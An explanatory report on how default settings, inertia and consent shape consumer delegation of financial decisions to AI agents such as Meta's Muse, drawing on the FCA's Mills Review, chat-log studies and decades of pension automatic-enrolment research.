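# Defaults, inertia and consent when people delegate financial decisions to AI

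## Financial agents and the settings they start with

An AI agent is an AI system that can answer questions and also take actions for a user, such as moving money or placing a trade. Technology companies now offer them to ordinary consumers, and some people have begun to let agents compare financial products, switch between them, invest and make payments. Every agent starts with settings chosen by its provider, and most users will probably leave many of them unchanged.

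Suppose a saver has £8,000 in an old account that pays 1% a year. She installs an agent, connects it to her bank and reaches a page of settings the provider has already filled in. The agent may read her balances every day and move up to £500 at a time without asking. It will look for "the best return", send her a monthly summary and keep its authority until she withdraws it. She presses "accept". If the agent moves her savings to an account that pays 4%, she earns about £240 more a year. She has also agreed to a definition of "best" that she hasn't seen and to a permission with no end date.

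The saver is invented, but people do leave large sums in accounts that pay little interest. The Investor (2026), in *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?*, a post on the British blog Monevator, cites an estimate of £327bn in accounts that pay less than 1.5%, but guesses that most of it consists of small forgotten sums. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, puts the money in low-interest accounts at £300bn. Sheldon Mills led that review, usually called the Mills Review, for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator.

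A default is what happens if a person does nothing. The saver pressed a button but did not change the individual settings, so each of them worked as a default. Inertia means staying with the current arrangement when another would suit the person better. Her years in the 1% account are an example, and so is keeping the agent long after a better one has appeared. An active choice design sets no default and requires people to state a decision. The saver would see a blank page and have to type in a limit before she could continue. Most of what researchers know about these designs comes from workplace pensions, where the majority of automatically enrolled workers stay enrolled.

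That page of settings raises three questions: whether accepting it leaves the saver better off, whether pressing the button counts as consent to what the agent does months later, and whether she would notice if the agent stopped serving her interests.

### Five delegation defaults

A delegation default is a starting setting that determines how far and on what terms an agent acts for someone who has not chosen a setting. Five of these defaults matter for financial decisions.

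1. Whether an agent is on.
2. Which agent it is.
3. How much it may do without asking.
4. What it aims for when the user has said nothing.
5. How long its authority lasts, and what it reports.

Most consumer agents are off by default. A person has to install the agent and then connect it to each service. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works this way. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that people choose which apps the agent connects to and how much access it gets. Inertia then keeps people from delegating, the reverse of its effect under automatic enrolment. If a bank switched on an agent for every customer and let them opt out, inertia would keep people delegating.

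People who don't shop around get whichever agent comes with their phone, messaging app or bank account. Mills lists several candidates for this default agent, including operating-system assistants, general-purpose apps and aggregators (services that gather many firms' products in one place). He warns that whoever owns the default may influence which products people see and how the agent ranks them. People who think they are only choosing an app may therefore also be partly choosing which products they are offered.

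The setting that users are most likely to see on a screen is how much an agent may do without asking. It determines which actions trigger an approval prompt, a request that the user accept or reject an action before the agent takes it. A limit can apply to an amount, a payee, a kind of transaction or a number of transactions. The saver's agent may move only £500 at a time, but nothing on her page caps the number of transfers, so sixteen of them would empty the account without a prompt.

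The agent's aim is harder to see. An instruction to find "the best return" leaves open whether the saver would lock her money away for a year, how much she wants to be able to withdraw at any time, and whether she minds using a bank she has never heard of. The agent has to fill those gaps, and it might use the highest advertised rate, a guess from her past spending, or a ranking that also earns the provider a commission. A setup page is unlikely to list all of these choices, and a user who never states a preference gets the provider's choice.

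An agent's authority might end after one purchase, after a month, or never. Reporting affects how long that authority lasts in practice, because a person who hears nothing from an agent has little occasion to withdraw its permission. Duration and reporting also affect how much risk the other settings carry. For example, a high spending limit that expires on Friday may expose a saver to less risk than a low one that runs for ten years.

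Some starting settings fall outside these five. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta may by default use people's queries to its models, though users can turn this off. This default concerns data and does not change what the agent may do with anyone's money.

### Five roles for the person

The Mills Review sorts uses of AI by the role left to the human. Mills takes the idea from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on levels of autonomy, and gives a small example of each role.

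| Role of the person | What the AI does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Helps on demand, as a tool | Summarises the terms of a product |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products while the user refines the search |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions that the person must authorise | Prepares a transfer for approval |
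| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Carries out approved actions and logs them for review |

"Consultant" is easy to misread. The consultant is the person, whom the AI consults, and at this level the person still makes the decision.

The main risks change along the scale. For an operator, the main concern is accuracy, since a wrong summary of an account's terms does harm only if the person relies on it. For collaborators and consultants, the problem is subtler: the AI's comparison starts to act like advice, and people may not challenge it enough. For an approver, much depends on how well someone set the permissions and safeguards beforehand. For the observer, Mills names consent, accountability, auditability and redress as the deeper risks, because the person no longer makes each decision. Consent then becomes "more continuous and conditional", in that the consumer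 sets boundaries once and the agent's later acts get their authority from that decision.

Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous. One person can also have several roles with the same agent. The saver is an observer for transfers up to £500 and an approver for larger ones, and she is an operator again if she asks the agent to explain a tax form.

The roles describe the third delegation default, how much the agent may do unasked, but little about the other four, so a person's role is not enough to tell whether the arrangement is a good one. One observer may have an agent that works only for her and reports weekly, while another has an agent that favours its maker's partners and has not sent a message in months.

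### What agents on sale may do with money

*The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the US research centre FinRegLab, reports that firms sometimes use "agent" for chatbots that give financial advice but cannot take any action. It also reports that in 2025 the leading general product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, needed the user's approval for a purchase, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers altogether.

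Muse goes further in some respects. It can browse shops, fill in forms, negotiate, and keep working after the user has closed the app. Meta says Muse checks with the user before making a purchase or sending an email. The same rule applied when Muse reached the UK in November 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), users must approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the store and saved a payment method.

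Muse can check out with Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe. At businesses that do not accept Link, Stripe issues the agent a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. This protects the user's card number and limits the loss from an unintended payment, but it does not stop the agent from making a bad choice. GeekRadar notes that an order for the wrong shoe size can still have a plausible total.

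Muse has more freedom when it isn't making a purchase. A separate system called Sentinel examines each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Axios reports that permissions can cover a single task, service, transaction or period, and that lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised go ahead without a prompt. Meta's executives justified this by saying that people who must approve every small thing may start approving by reflex. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* also describes time-limited permissions and a distinction between reading an account and acting on it.

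Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and users can withdraw access at any time. Meta did not state in its launch announcement how long a permission lasts if the user sets no period. This matters for standing requests because, as GeekRadar observes, an instruction to keep looking for a gift can stay active after the chat where it began has ended.

Muse carries no advertising, and Meta says it does not share people's conversations with its advertising systems. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring "commerce opportunities" as a further source of revenue. Most people pay nothing for the agent (subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month), so Meta has to fund their use some other way. None of this shows that Muse steers anyone's purchases, but Meta's incentive to make it do so could grow after people have become used to the agent.

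The invented saver would still have trouble using Muse to do what she did above. Meta's launch announcement covers buying things, selling a car and lowering a bill, but not moving savings or investing. Before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the agent would track expenses in users' bank accounts, which requires only read access. Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, has built a link with Sierra, which makes agents for businesses. *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that ask customers mid-conversation for permission to connect their accounts. A person halfway through refinancing a loan will probably say yes. The US brokerage Robinhood has its own approval settings for agents.

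Large US banks have blocked outside AI agents that would move money. In October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, announced that the bank was blocking these agents from logging in to customer accounts or taking actions in them. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he cited security risks. Within a week, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that four of the country's biggest banks were blocking such agents.

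*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi forbids agents to log in or make transactions but lets customers share read-only data through some outside providers. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working out who bears the loss when an agent's payment goes wrong. Besides real concerns about security and liability, the banks have a commercial one, because lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more.

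Smaller US banks, by contrast, give agents access, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. Retailers are also split. Shopify has opened its checkout to Muse, while Amazon blocks the agent from its site, as Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*. A customer's existing bank and shops therefore determine much of what any agent can do for her, whatever settings she chooses.

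### What people say they would delegate, and what they do

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) drew on a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers. The review reports that one in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them.

Being open to the idea is weaker than agreeing to particular settings, and the figure does not show how many of these people would want to approve each action and how many would let an agent act within limits. Demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices feel complex or high-stakes and mistakes cost the most. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. In the United States, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported when Muse launched that most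 consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

Records of actual use show far less delegation than one in five. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, obtained the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 6,304 paid volunteers in the United States and India, about 1.5 million messages from August to October 2025. They split the histories into single-topic chats, selected those about financial services, and trained a classifier to label what the user wanted. Eleven of the twelve labels were grouped into three levels, leaving out the label for requests to generate things such as emails, code or images. In "Inform" chats the user wants facts or explanations, in "Shape" chats the user wants analysis or a recommendation, and in "Act" chats the user wants the AI to carry something out.

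Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one financial chat in the three months. Among the financial chats in the US, 63.5% involved informing and 58.6% involved shaping (one chat can count under both). Only 0.3% of financial chats in the US and 0.1% in India asked the AI to act. These requests came from 0.8% of the American users (roughly 20 people) and 0.4% of the Indian users (roughly 15). Nearly all of them gave exact instructions, mostly for budgeting and tracking. Requests that leave the decision to the AI, such as "find the best savings account and move my money", rounded to zero in both countries.

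The zero is approximate, because the classifier could have missed some cases. Real examples of such requests were so scarce that Bilal and colleagues trained it for that label almost entirely on synthetic ones (96%), and across all labels it scored about 71 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. It is unlikely to have missed many, because the team found that requests to act made up under 1% of the conversations when they assembled the training data. The volunteers were also younger than the general population (58% of the Americans were under 35, compared with 29% of US adults), and younger people would if anything be keener to make such requests.

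A better reason for caution is that chatbots in 2025 could hardly do what the survey asked about. Few people will type "move my money" into a product that refuses bank transfers, so the histories reflect what the products could do as much as what people were willing to delegate. The two studies also cover different countries, and one records what people say they would accept while the other records what they typed. Some of the gap between 20% and 0.8% surely exists because people often don't do what they say they would, but it is hard to tell how much until products that can do these tasks are available.

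The chat data end in October 2025, about ten months before Muse went on sale. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November 2026. That number includes people who use it for email or travel plans, and the number who have let it pay for something could be much smaller.

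## How long people stay with automatic enrolment

The usual workplace pension in the United States is the 401(k), an individual account that a worker pays into from her salary and invests as she chooses. Many employers add a match, such as 50 cents for every dollar the worker puts in, up to a limit. Under the older opt-in design, a new employee has to sign up to start saving, whereas automatic enrolment puts her in the plan unless she opts out. The default contribution is usually between 3% and 6% of gross pay (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*). The money goes into a default fund if she doesn't choose one. She can change the rate or the fund, or leave the plan, at any time.

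Automatic escalation raises a worker's contribution rate on set dates unless she opts out of the increases. A typical plan adds one percentage point of pay a year up to a cap, so someone who starts at 3% and never looks at her account reaches 6% after three years.

Several countries, including the UK, Italy and New Zealand, now require automatic enrolment, and a 2022 US law requires most new 401(k) plans to use both automatic enrolment and automatic escalation. The case for such laws is that defaults work, which can mean that they change what people have in the first months, that people stay with them for years, or that people end up with more wealth. The evidence for an early effect is very strong. But people stay with some parts of a default much longer than others, and estimates of the long-run gain are now much lower than in the first studies.

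### The first fifteen months

In April 1998 a large American health-care and insurance company began enrolling new employees automatically. It set their contribution at 3% of pay and put all of it in a money market fund, a low-risk fund that behaves much like a savings account. People hired in the year before the change still had to sign up. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared the two groups when both had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% among those who had to sign up and 86% among those the company enrolled.

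The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, which could have distorted the comparison. Madrian and Shea checked this against an earlier group of employees and found that the waiting period made almost no difference. Automatic enrolment also narrowed the gaps between groups. Participation across pay bands had ranged from 13% to 68%, and afterwards it ranged from 80% to 95%.

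Most of the new employees also kept the default contribution rate and fund. About 61% of them were contributing exactly 3%, with all their money in the money market fund. Only 1% of the people hired earlier had picked that combination, so it is very unlikely that the default just happened to match what most workers wanted.

The default lowered saving for some workers. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees were contributing 3% when they would otherwise have chosen another rate. The average rate among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying these rates by participation gives an average across all employees that rose from about 2.7% of pay to about 3.8%, a much smaller increase than the rise in participation from 37% to 86%.

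Madrian and Shea also simulated the next twenty years, assuming that nobody ever changed their contribution rate or investments. Typical total savings under automatic enrolment fell behind those under the old opt-in plan by the fourth year, because 3% is a low rate and money market funds earn little. For people with small balances, automatic enrolment stayed ahead for longer, until year 19 at the 25th percentile (the balance that a quarter of employees fall below). Madrian and Shea call the simulation a worst case, since people were already moving away from the default when the data ended.

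Over the 15 months of data, nearly everyone who opted out of the plan did so in the first month, and after that participation stayed at around 85%. But the share of participants who still had both the default contribution rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57%.

Beshears and colleagues later found the same early jump at other large employers, where automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring. By 36 months the gap had narrowed to between 31 and 34 points, because workers under opt-in plans kept signing up. The default contribution rate also mattered. When one employer raised it from 3% to 6%, the share of workers contributing 6% after 15 to 24 months rose from 24% to 49%.

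### Passive savers in Denmark

A worker can stay in a pension plan and still undo its effect by saving less elsewhere, which an employer's records will not show. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012) followed people who changed jobs, using 41 million observations from Danish tax records, which cover both pensions and ordinary accounts.

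Danish employers typically pay a fixed share of earnings into each worker's pension, and the share differs between firms. When workers moved to firms that paid at least three percentage points more, their employer contributions rose by an average of 5.6% of earnings. Workers who already saved as much as they wanted could have offset this by cutting their own voluntary contributions, but on average those fell by only 0.11% of earnings. Across all job changes, total saving rose by about 0.8 kroner for every extra krone the employer paid in.

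Chetty and colleagues conclude that at least 85% of people are "passive savers", who don't adjust their own saving when automatic contributions change. The active minority tended to be wealthier and more financially sophisticated. The extra saving lasted at least ten years after the job change and left people with more wealth at retirement, so this is the best evidence that automatic saving can have a lifetime effect.

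The Danish 85% figure is weaker evidence about defaults, because workers could not opt out of the employer's contributions. It is the share of people who did not offset a contribution they had to accept. The share who would stay with a contribution they could refuse may be much lower. Denmark also taxes early withdrawals at 60%, and only 2.2% of people in a given year take money out before they turn 60.

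From 1998 to 2003, Denmark required people to put 1% of their earnings into a retirement account. Chetty and Friedman (2013), in a short summary of the same research, report that total saving rose sharply when the scheme began and dropped sharply in 2004, after it ended. Those years of automatic saving don't seem to have left people with a habit of saving more.

### Why the long-run estimate shrank

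The simplest way to project the early American results forward is to assume that the extra saving in a worker's first year continues. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Smaller than We Thought?*, using the records of US employers. They identified 86 introductions of automatic policies and kept nine in which the change applied only to new employees, no further automatic policy followed within five years, and contribution data were available. Four firms had started automatic enrolment, two had added escalation to their existing automatic enrolment, and three had introduced both at once. At each firm, they compared people hired in the year after the change (62,430 across all nine firms) with people hired in the year before (55,937).

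They needed a measure that could compare someone who left after six months with someone who stayed for ten years. For each worker they calculated the constant share of pay that would have built the pension pot she kept when she left, at a return of 5% a year:

c = 12 × b × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

Here b is the pot as a fraction of a year's pay, after any withdrawals, and T is the number of months the worker spent at the firm. Suppose a worker pays in 4% of her salary for two years, leaves before she has earned the right to the employer's match, and cashes out half her pot. She counts as having saved 2% of her salary. The calculation assumes that she will do the same in every later job, under the same plan rules.

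Averaged over the nine firms, the simple projection gave a gain of 2.6% of income. With everything included, the gain was 0.6%. Beshears and colleagues set out the steps for the four firms that introduced enrolment alone:

| What the estimate takes into account | Gain from automatic enrolment (% of income) |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour in the first year, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Behaviour over five years | 1.8 |
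| Employer contributions forfeited by people who leave early | 1.5 |
| Money withdrawn, nearly all of it on leaving the job | 0.6 |

Escalation did less. Adding it to existing enrolment raised saving by 0.2% of income, and introducing the two together raised it by 0.8%.

The drop from 2.2 to 1.8 occurs because workers who have to sign up for themselves eventually do, and then raise their contribution rates faster than workers their employer enrolled. Pension savers are less passive than many economists had assumed. At the firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, about half of the workers still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

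Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found that the gains faded in the same way in a much larger sample, which covered more than 100 US plans and a representative panel of UK workers. The familiar large gains appeared at 12 months, but by 36 months they had weakened and the average increase in savings was modest. A model with a switching cost of only about $250 fit the pattern. Automatic enrolment also made savings markedly less unequal, which is consistent with what Madrian and Shea saw among people with small balances.

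Most people also did not accept escalation. Earlier work by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler had put acceptance at about 85%, but for all except one of their plans they could see only whether people had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contribution rates rose. In 21 plans with default escalation, 43% of the workers still employed accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The comparison group's contributions grew almost as fast, so many of those who accepted would have raised their rates at a similar pace anyway.

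These acceptance rates may be unusually low. In plans run by Vanguard, a large pension provider, about 60% of workers accepted each of the first three increases, perhaps because the dates were less noticeable. When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's rates, the gain from escalation alone rose to 0.9% of income and the gain from both policies together rose to 1.1%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that none of the extra workers who accepted would have raised their contributions otherwise.

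Changing jobs reduces the gain in several ways. At the nine firms, between 43% and 90% of workers had left within five years. At one firm, about a fifth had left by the fourth month, before automatic enrolment took effect. Many employers also let workers keep matching contributions only after a minimum time in the job (vesting), and at four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years kept none of them. A worker who moves to another firm with escalation usually starts again at the lowest contribution rate.

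The biggest loss comes from withdrawals. When people left a job, 42% of the money in their accounts was paid out as cash instead of staying in a pension. Some people chose to cash out, even though they owed income tax on the money and, if they were under 59½, usually a 10% penalty. Employers also made some of these withdrawals, because during the study period they could close any account worth less than $1,000 and post the worker a cheque. For example, a worker on $30,000 a year whose employer enrols her at 3% puts in $900 over 12 months. If she leaves then, her employer may close the account without her having decided anything. Nearly all the money in accounts below $1,000 was paid out as cash. The share dropped to about 50% just above that level and was around 35% for balances between $10,000 and $20,000.

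Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so affected workers lost about 9 percentage points more of their balances than the comparison group did. The estimate for enrolment fell by 1.6 points, of which withdrawals explain 0.9.

Nine firms are a small sample, and their results varied a good deal. One firm with a 5% default saw almost no lasting gain, because its employees already saved a lot. But there are good reasons to think the general picture is right. Alight, the pension administrator that supplied the data, found that among its more than two million participants, 40% of those who left their jobs cashed out everything. Some of the team's assumptions also make automatic enrolment look better, such as treating money rolled over into another pension as saved for good and assuming that workers repay every loan they take from their accounts.

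Beshears and colleagues point out that a worker between jobs may badly need cash. Her pension can then serve as an emergency fund, though she pays a tax penalty to withdraw from it. A low figure for retirement saving therefore does not mean that the policy failed the people it enrolled.

Borrowing also offsets some of the gain. When the UK introduced automatic enrolment, it randomly assigned starting dates to small employers, which let researchers isolate the policy's effect. Beshears and colleagues report that each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension contributions and about £7 to their unsecured debt, so debt offset around a fifth of the new saving. Loan defaults fell slightly and more people took out mortgages, which makes the effect on total wealth hard to determine. In an earlier version of the paper on saving dynamics, Choukhmane (2019) predicted that the long-term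 effect on wealth would be negligible except for people with the lowest lifetime earnings.

### When most people opt out

Germany has millions of "mini-jobs", which paid at most €450 a month at the time of the study. Workers in these jobs can choose whether to pay into the public pension. Until 2013 they had to opt in, but since then anyone starting a mini-job has been enrolled unless they opt out. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) used monthly administrative records to compare jobs that began just before the change with jobs that began just after.

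Only about 6% of workers had enrolled under the old rule. The new default raised enrolment by 23 percentage points in the first month, but roughly seven in ten workers were still outside the pension, almost all because they had opted out immediately. After a year in the job, the gap between workers under the old and new rules had narrowed to 16 points. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues say this was mainly because workers who keep a mini-job for a year were more likely to enrol even under the old rule. Few of the workers who stayed in at first opted out later.

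Some workers started mini-jobs under both rules, so the team could see how the same person behaved when the default changed. Only 17% followed the default each time, and 63% stayed out of the pension each time.

The German figure of 17% is much lower than the Danish 85%, but the workers faced very different choices. A German mini-jobber at the top of the pay range gave up about €17.50 a month for a fairly small increase in her pension. Her employer paid the same contribution whether she enrolled or not, and she could opt out with a one-page form. The default had a bigger effect on workers close to qualifying for benefits such as early retirement, who had more to gain by staying, and on the minority who did not know whether they were enrolled.

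Evidence from the UK is similar. Choi and colleagues note that opt-out rates did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution increased from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%. But workers who opted out also gave up more money, because the employer contribution they lost grew from 1% to 3%. Whether people stay passive depends heavily on what they stand to lose, so no single percentage of the population can be called passive.

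How long people stay also depends on income. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 74% of workers earning less than $20,000 had kept every default, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. Lower-income workers can be more likely to stay even when the default suits few people. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* reports that the workers who stayed at that rate had unusually low incomes.

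### An agent that outlasts the job

An employer's default ends when someone leaves the job, but an AI agent on her phone or connected to her bank account could stay in place through many jobs. Some of these findings should therefore apply much better than others to AI agents.

The early effect of automatic enrolment probably carries over to AI agents. If an agent arrives with a limit of £500 per transfer, most users are likely to have the same limit a few months later. But the effect may be weaker for people who install an agent themselves, because they have just made a decision and may be paying more attention than usual. Chetty and colleagues found that when Denmark cut a pension subsidy in 1999, people who were opening a new pension that year responded much more than people who already had one. If a bank switched on an agent for all its customers, the German pension result suggests that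 many would refuse, provided that refusing was easy and the agent offered them little.

People may well keep an agent longer than they keep a workplace default. Much of the erosion of the American gains from automatic enrolment happened when people changed jobs, and a new job need not interrupt an agent. Choi and colleagues call the move between jobs a key weakness of the US system, and suggest building a way to carry a worker's higher contribution rate to her next employer. A personal agent could do that, or collect small pension pots before an employer closes them.

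The same continuity would preserve a bad setting. A worker who spent three years in a money market fund at least got a new plan, with new defaults, when she changed employers. If an agent's authority never expires, its user gets no such fresh start and would have to notice and change the bad setting herself. Pension savers do change their settings over the years, but a contribution rate is a single number on a statement, which is much easier to check than the rule an agent uses to rank savings accounts.

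Switching from one AI agent to another could cause the same problem as changing jobs. Choi and colleagues describe another of Choukhmane's findings, that people whose employer had enrolled them automatically were less likely to save in their next job's pension if they had to sign up for it, but not if the next employer also enrolled them. Someone who has relied on an agent for years might similarly neglect her savings after buying a phone on which the new agent is switched off, though nobody has tested this.

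The estimates of long-run saving carry over least to AI agents. The gain of 0.6% of income reflects American rules on matching contributions, small accounts and withdrawals, most of which have no counterpart in an ordinary savings account. Also, an agent that finds a better interest rate deals with money people have already saved, whereas automatic enrolment changes how much they save.

Two of the reasons for the shrinking estimates still apply. First, people catch up on their own. The saver whose agent moved her £8,000 gains about £240 a year, but if she would have moved it herself two years later, the agent has earned her about £480 in total, not £240 a year for life. Second, people spend money they can reach. Danish savers, who faced a 60% tax on early withdrawals, kept their extra savings for a decade, while American workers leaving their employers, who usually faced a 10% penalty, cashed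 out 42% of their balances. The saver can withdraw her interest from an easy-access account without penalty, and an agent that also pays her bills may spend the interest on them.

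## Why people leave a default unchanged

A year after the saver installed her agent, its limit is still the default £500 per transfer, although £200 would suit her better. She may have found the menu too much bother, or meant to change the limit and kept putting it off. She may also have assumed that the provider had a good reason for choosing £500. A shorter menu might help in the first case, a reminder in the second and an explanation of the default in the third.

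| Cause | Why the saver leaves the limit at £500 | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching cost | She has to log in again and find the right menu | More people change the setting when the provider removes steps |
| Present bias | She intends to do it, but next week | People who give extra weight to the present stay longer, and they accept a chore more readily if it is a week away |
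| Inattention | She has forgotten that there is a limit | A plain reminder leads people to change it |
| Effort of thinking the choice through | She doesn't know what limit she wants | Help with the decision leads people to change it, but a plain reminder does not |
| Reading the default as advice | She thinks the provider recommends £500 | Fewer people stay once they learn that the value was picked at random |
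| Anchoring | £500 has come to seem a normal amount | People who do change the setting choose values close to the default |

A switching cost is the time, effort and money a person thinks it takes to leave an arrangement. Strictly, this includes the mental effort of making the decision, but it helps to treat that effort separately because a provider can shorten a menu without making the decision easier.

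Researchers can rarely distinguish these causes using company records alone, because all six would lead many people to keep the default. They need an experiment, or a change in the default that people would respond to differently depending on the cause.

### How a small cost produces a long delay

Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. It keeps people at a default only if leaving takes some effort, though a small effort can be enough.

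Suppose that leaving takes a one-off effort worth c, and that staying costs b a week. A present-biased person multiplies everything that falls later by a factor β, which is below 1. If she acts today, she bears the whole of c. If she expects to act next week instead, both the effort and the extra week's loss fall later, so waiting seems to cost only β(c + b). She waits whenever this is less than c, which works out as:

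b < c(1 − β)/β

With c = $50 and β = 0.8, the threshold is $12.50 a week. Someone who is losing $5 a week compares $50 of effort today with 0.8 × $55 = $44 if she waits until next week, so she waits. She makes the same choice every week. Each delay seems to cost her only $5, but after a year she has lost $260. A person with the same $50 cost and no present bias would act at once, because she would save $50 within ten weeks.

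Most of the damage comes from her belief that she will act next week. If she foresaw her delays, she would accept a wait of two weeks (0.8 × $60 = $48) but not three (0.8 × $65 = $52), and would lose at most $10. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue) concludes more generally that, for one-off tasks whose cost comes first, a small present bias can severely harm only people who are naive about it.

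The invented saver loses £240 a year, or about £4.60 a week, by leaving her money in her old account. If moving it takes £50 worth of effort and her β is 0.8, she will keep putting it off.

In the delay model, a slightly bad default can do more harm than a terrible one. A person losing $13 a week acts immediately, while a person losing $12 a week waits and loses $624 over a year. In an early paper on the best choice of default, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found that a default far from what a procrastinator wants may leave her better off, because she opts out sooner. Laibson and Beshears (2025) found that a quarter of employees in the pension plan with a 12% default were still at that rate 12 months after joining, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. This fits the delay model, but also a plain switching cost with no present bias.

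The model overstates inertia because it holds the cost of acting fixed. In real life the effort varies from week to week, and a free afternoon may be enough to get the job done. Even in the model, the person losing $5 a week would act if something cut the cost below $20.

### The salary accounts in Afghanistan

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) is the best attempt to separate the reasons people keep a default. It reports an experiment at Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which already paid its staff through their phones. Roshan gave 949 employees a new savings account. Employees were randomly assigned to have either 0% or 5% of their monthly salary paid into it by default. They were also randomly assigned a match from Roshan of 0%, 25% or 50% of what they saved over six months.

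Employees could not change their match. They could set their contribution anywhere between 0% and 10% of salary by telling the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text. They could withdraw their savings at any time, but lost the match if they did so within the six months.

After two months, 68% of those who had started at 5% were saving, against 28% of those who had started at 0%. The gap of 40 percentage points varied with the match:

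| Employer's match | Saving, default 0% | Saving, default 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the default raised participation by about as much as a 50% match. Getting the same participation from matching alone would have cost Roshan about $88 per employee. The default raised the amount people saved by only about as much as a 25% match, because most of those who opted in chose the 10% maximum.

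Advice can hardly explain these results. Human resources staff had told everyone that a lottery set the starting rates, so employees had little reason to think the company recommended 5%. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose that rate. When the team asked 428 employees why they had or hadn't changed their contribution, none mentioned the employer. The experiment therefore shows that a default can be powerful without being read as advice, but not how much advice matters in an ordinary workplace, where the employer does choose the default.

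The steps for switching were simple, and 87% of employees said they fully understood the account. But just over 70% knew that they could change their rate by calling human resources, so some of the rest may have left it unchanged because they didn't know how to change it.

By the end of February almost all switching had stopped, and the team began trying to get people to switch. Each month it phoned a random half of the staff to ask about their finances, which might have reminded them of the account. Three of 441 people changed their rate that day or the next. The team also texted some employees their current rate and the number to call to change it, and 6 of 224 changed their rate. Inattention probably mattered a little at the start, since 22 people switched just after the first payday, when they saw how much had been deducted from their salary. But it does not explain why so many people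 kept their rate after that.

An offer of help had a larger effect. Human resources staff called a random half of the employees and offered to explain the account, calculate how much they would have at different contribution rates, and change the rate during the call. Of the 469 employees in this group, 54 (11.5%) changed their rate. Help with the arithmetic seems to have been the decisive part. Of the 295 who went through the consultation, 95 asked for help with the calculations, and 47 of them changed their rate, compared with 7 of the other 200.

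This is good evidence that thinking the choice through was an obstacle, but other explanations are possible. Employees chose whether to ask for the sums, and those who already wanted to change may have been more likely to ask. The call also saved them the trouble of contacting human resources. And 49 of the 54 changes were increases, so some employees may have taken a call from their employer as encouragement to save more.

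The Afghan study measured present bias by having employees choose between real payments on different dates. Employees with a high β (1.36, the 90th percentile) were 9 percentage points less likely to still be at the default than those with a low β (0.67, the 10th percentile), which indicates stronger present bias. How much employees discounted the future in general made no difference. This second result helps to interpret earlier work. *Procrastination, Present-Biased Preferences, and Financial Behaviors* (Brown and Previtero, 2014) classed people as procrastinators if they chose their health plan on the last possible day. Those people also took longer to join their pension plan and were more likely to keep its default investments. They might simply have cared less about the future in general, but the Afghan study measured that separately from present bias.

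The team also tested procrastination directly by offering some employees an immediate consultation and others one a week later. Acceptance was 73% for the immediate call and 79% for the later one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider among present-biased employees, but this result weakened once the team added a full set of controls. The evidence for present bias is therefore mainly a correlation, along with anecdotes such as that of an employee who had meant to change his rate in each of the six months but never found time to work out how it would affect his budget.

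Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the two causes work together, because present-biased people keep postponing the effort of deciding how much to save. This seems the most likely explanation, but nearly nine in ten people made no change even after the consultation. Some of them had already switched, and others may have been content.

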